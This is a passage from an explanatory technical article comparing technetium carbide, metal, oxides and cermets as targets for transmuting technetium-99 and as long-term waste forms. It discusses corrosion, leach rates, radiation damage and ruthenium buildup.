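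The carbon would slow few neutrons inside the target. Even in the mixture with 20% graphite, a neutron travels about 3 centimetres between collisions with carbon nuclei and loses only about 14% of its energy each time it hits one. Most neutrons would cross a target a few millimetres thick without hitting any carbon. A separate moderator around the target would slow neutrons much better.

### Water, oxygen and radiation

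A carbide that is stable on the phase diagram will not separate into metal and graphite, but it can still react with oxygen. Tc₆C releases only 0.017 eV per technetium atom when it forms from metal and graphite, while technetium metal releases about 4.7 eV per atom when it burns to the dioxide, TcO₂. A little carbon in the lattice therefore hardly changes technetium's tendency to oxidise, although it could change the rate.

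The best available hint about speed comes from research on catalysts. Cherkasov and colleagues and Khanin's group want to use technetium carbide to support platinum particles, which help to make hydrogen from water. They put the carbide in sulfuric acid with a dissolved platinum salt. The platinum ions take electrons from the carbide and settle on it as metal, while the carbide oxidises approximately as follows:

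TcₓC + 2x H₂O → x TcO₂ + C + 4x H⁺ + 4x e⁻

The platinum particles took several days to form at room temperature, much longer than on molybdenum or tungsten carbide. Cherkasov's group attributes this to the slowness of the reaction and to the higher electrode potential of technetium and its carbides, which makes them harder to oxidise. This is encouraging for storage, but the groups did not compare the carbide with technetium metal or measure how much technetium dissolved.

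Popova and colleagues tested the metal more directly by exposing technetium foil and two kinds of technetium coating to fresh groundwater and seawater. The foil lasted best, and an amorphous coating oxidised more readily than a crystalline one. In the Barents Sea, iron, calcium and magnesium minerals built up in the bacterial film on the samples, and barnacles and mussels settled there, possibly because the minerals blocked the beta radiation. The group recommends heating coatings in a reducing gas to crystallise them fully. Carbides made by decomposing a salt could also corrode faster than solid foil, whatever their composition, because the process gives a fine powder with a large surface area.

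Researchers have measured leach rates for other materials, meaning how much material water removes from each square centimetre of surface per day. Boitsova heated the iron–phenanthroline precipitate in a reducing gas to turn it into an alloy of iron, technetium and tin. The most resistant version was 70% FeTc₁.₉ and 30% FeTcSn₁.₉ by weight. Pivovar and colleagues tested Portland cement with additives meant to suppress bacteria, some of which also helped the cement retain technetium.

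| Material | Leach rate, grams per cm² per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iron–technetium–tin alloy | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | Boitsova |
| Cement with iron(II) and a tin salt | about 10⁻⁷ | cited by Boitsova |
| Portland cement with the best additive, after 90 days | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Pivovar and colleagues |

If the alloy has a density of about 10 grams per cubic centimetre and the leach rate stays constant, water would remove about 5 mm of it during one half-life of technetium-99 (211,000 years). A thick block could keep most of its technetium for that long, although no laboratory test can confirm that the rate would stay constant over such a period. No comparable leach rate appears to exist for a technetium carbide, so the carbide cannot be ranked against the alloy or the metal.

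Radiation is a separate threat because it knocks atoms out of place. If a technetium nucleus captures a neutron and emits the extra 6.8 million electronvolts (eV) as a single gamma ray, it recoils with about 250 eV. It usually emits several weaker gamma rays and recoils less, but displacing an atom in a metal takes only a few tens of eV. Fast neutrons displace many more atoms. Judging from the 2016 energies, ordering the carbon in Tc₈C or Tc₆C lowers the energy by only about 0.1 eV per carbon atom. Irradiation would therefore repeatedly disrupt the ordering, which would survive only if the target were hot enough for carbon to move back into place but not so hot that disorder became the stable state.

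Storage does much less damage. When technetium-99 undergoes beta decay, the ruthenium nucleus it leaves recoils with only about 2 eV, too little to knock the atom out of its place in the crystal. The fastest beta particles could still dislodge some carbon atoms.

### Metal, oxide or carbide?

On present evidence, technetium metal is a better target than carbide. It contains more technetium per cubic centimetre, chemists know how to make it into foil, and it has already been irradiated at Petten and Dimitrovgrad. In two symposium contributions, German and colleagues name both metal and carbide as able to withstand the heat and radiation in a reactor, but they present no irradiation results for carbide. Carbide's clearest advantage is in manufacture. Its free carbon helps hold the material together, and making it from the organic salts doesn't require hydrogen, which is flammable.

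Oxides are more plausible for storage than for transmutation. Technetium dioxide barely dissolves, but it contains less than half as much technetium per cubic centimetre as the metal, and oxygen can turn it back into pertechnetate, especially at high temperatures. Spinels, a family of oxide minerals, could hold technetium while it goes into glass, but early experiments showed that technetium in magnetite, an iron spinel, turned back into volatile pertechnetate when heated with oxygen. Lee, Um and colleagues (2016), in *Impeding 99Tc(IV) mobility in novel waste forms*, tried to prevent this by adding other metals. Computer simulations predicted that cobalt would help most, followed by zinc and then nickel, and experiments at 700 °C confirmed this order. German also suggests technetium sulfide as a target material.

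Another option is a cermet, a composite of metal and ceramic. Fedoseev, Bessonov and colleagues (2023), in *Preparation of Tc-NpO2 metal-ceramic compositions and their imitators*, combined technetium with neptunium dioxide to store two long-lived elements together, and measured how fast each leached out. Sitanskaia, who worked on the same project, reports that more metal made the composite stronger and less brittle. The composite needed at least four parts technetium to one part neptunium dioxide.

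As a target, this cermet would produce ruthenium badly contaminated with Ru-106, because neptunium is an actinide. If the 4:1 ratio is by weight, the cermet contains about 0.2 grams of neptunium per gram of technetium, about 40 million times the limit set by the Russian group behind the Dimitrovgrad experiment.

That matters only if someone wants to sell the ruthenium. Vakhrushin and Zherebtsov, who work on Russia's Proryv programme for fast reactors, consider extracting it uneconomic. They would instead reprocess irradiated targets together with spent fuel, at about one target per thousand fuel assemblies, and keep recycling the technetium until none is left.

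### What ruthenium does to the carbide

Transmutation gradually destroys the chemical basis of the carbide by turning technetium into ruthenium. Wang and colleagues found no stable ruthenium carbide, and inserting a carbon atom into ruthenium requires 1.70 eV, too much for ordinary DFT errors to change that conclusion.

Ruthenium could matter by the time about a quarter of the technetium has decayed. Each carbon atom sits in a gap between six metal atoms. If a fraction f of the technetium has become ruthenium, scattered at random, a fraction (1 − f)⁶ of the gaps still have only technetium around them. In Tc₆C, carbon fills one gap in six. The share of gaps without ruthenium falls to one in six when f is 26%, and to one in 64 when f is 50%.

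Beyond about 26% conversion, some carbon atoms must therefore have ruthenium neighbours or leave the metal as graphite. This could happen earlier if carbon atoms repel each other, because they could not then fill every favourable gap. It could happen later if the target is too cool for carbon to move. The first test at Petten converted only about 6% of the technetium, but the discs in Dimitrovgrad reached 71%, far past the 26% limit. The change would start near the surface, where ruthenium builds up fastest.

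The Kyoto experiments indirectly support this. Okazoe and colleagues estimated the carbon content of their particles from the size of the unit cell. The carbon content fell from 0.59 carbon atoms per metal atom in pure molybdenum carbide to 0.41 when 47% of the metal was ruthenium. With 86% ruthenium, the crystals were hexagonal and held almost no carbon. The exact percentages do not apply to technetium, because the experiments used molybdenum and because hydrogen in the furnace may have removed some of the carbon, as it does from technetium carbide.

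The target should not swell as carbon leaves the metal. A carbon atom takes up about 8.8 Å³ in graphite, almost exactly the volume it adds to the metal in German's carbon-rich samples. Ruthenium atoms also take up about 5% less room than technetium atoms, so a fully converted target would shrink by about 4%. Mechanical weakening is a greater risk. The material already becomes more brittle as ruthenium builds up, and graphite that collects between the metal grains could weaken it further.

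Technetium-99 also decays into ruthenium without a reactor, so a carbide in storage would undergo the same change, but much more slowly. It would reach 26% ruthenium after about 91,000 years.
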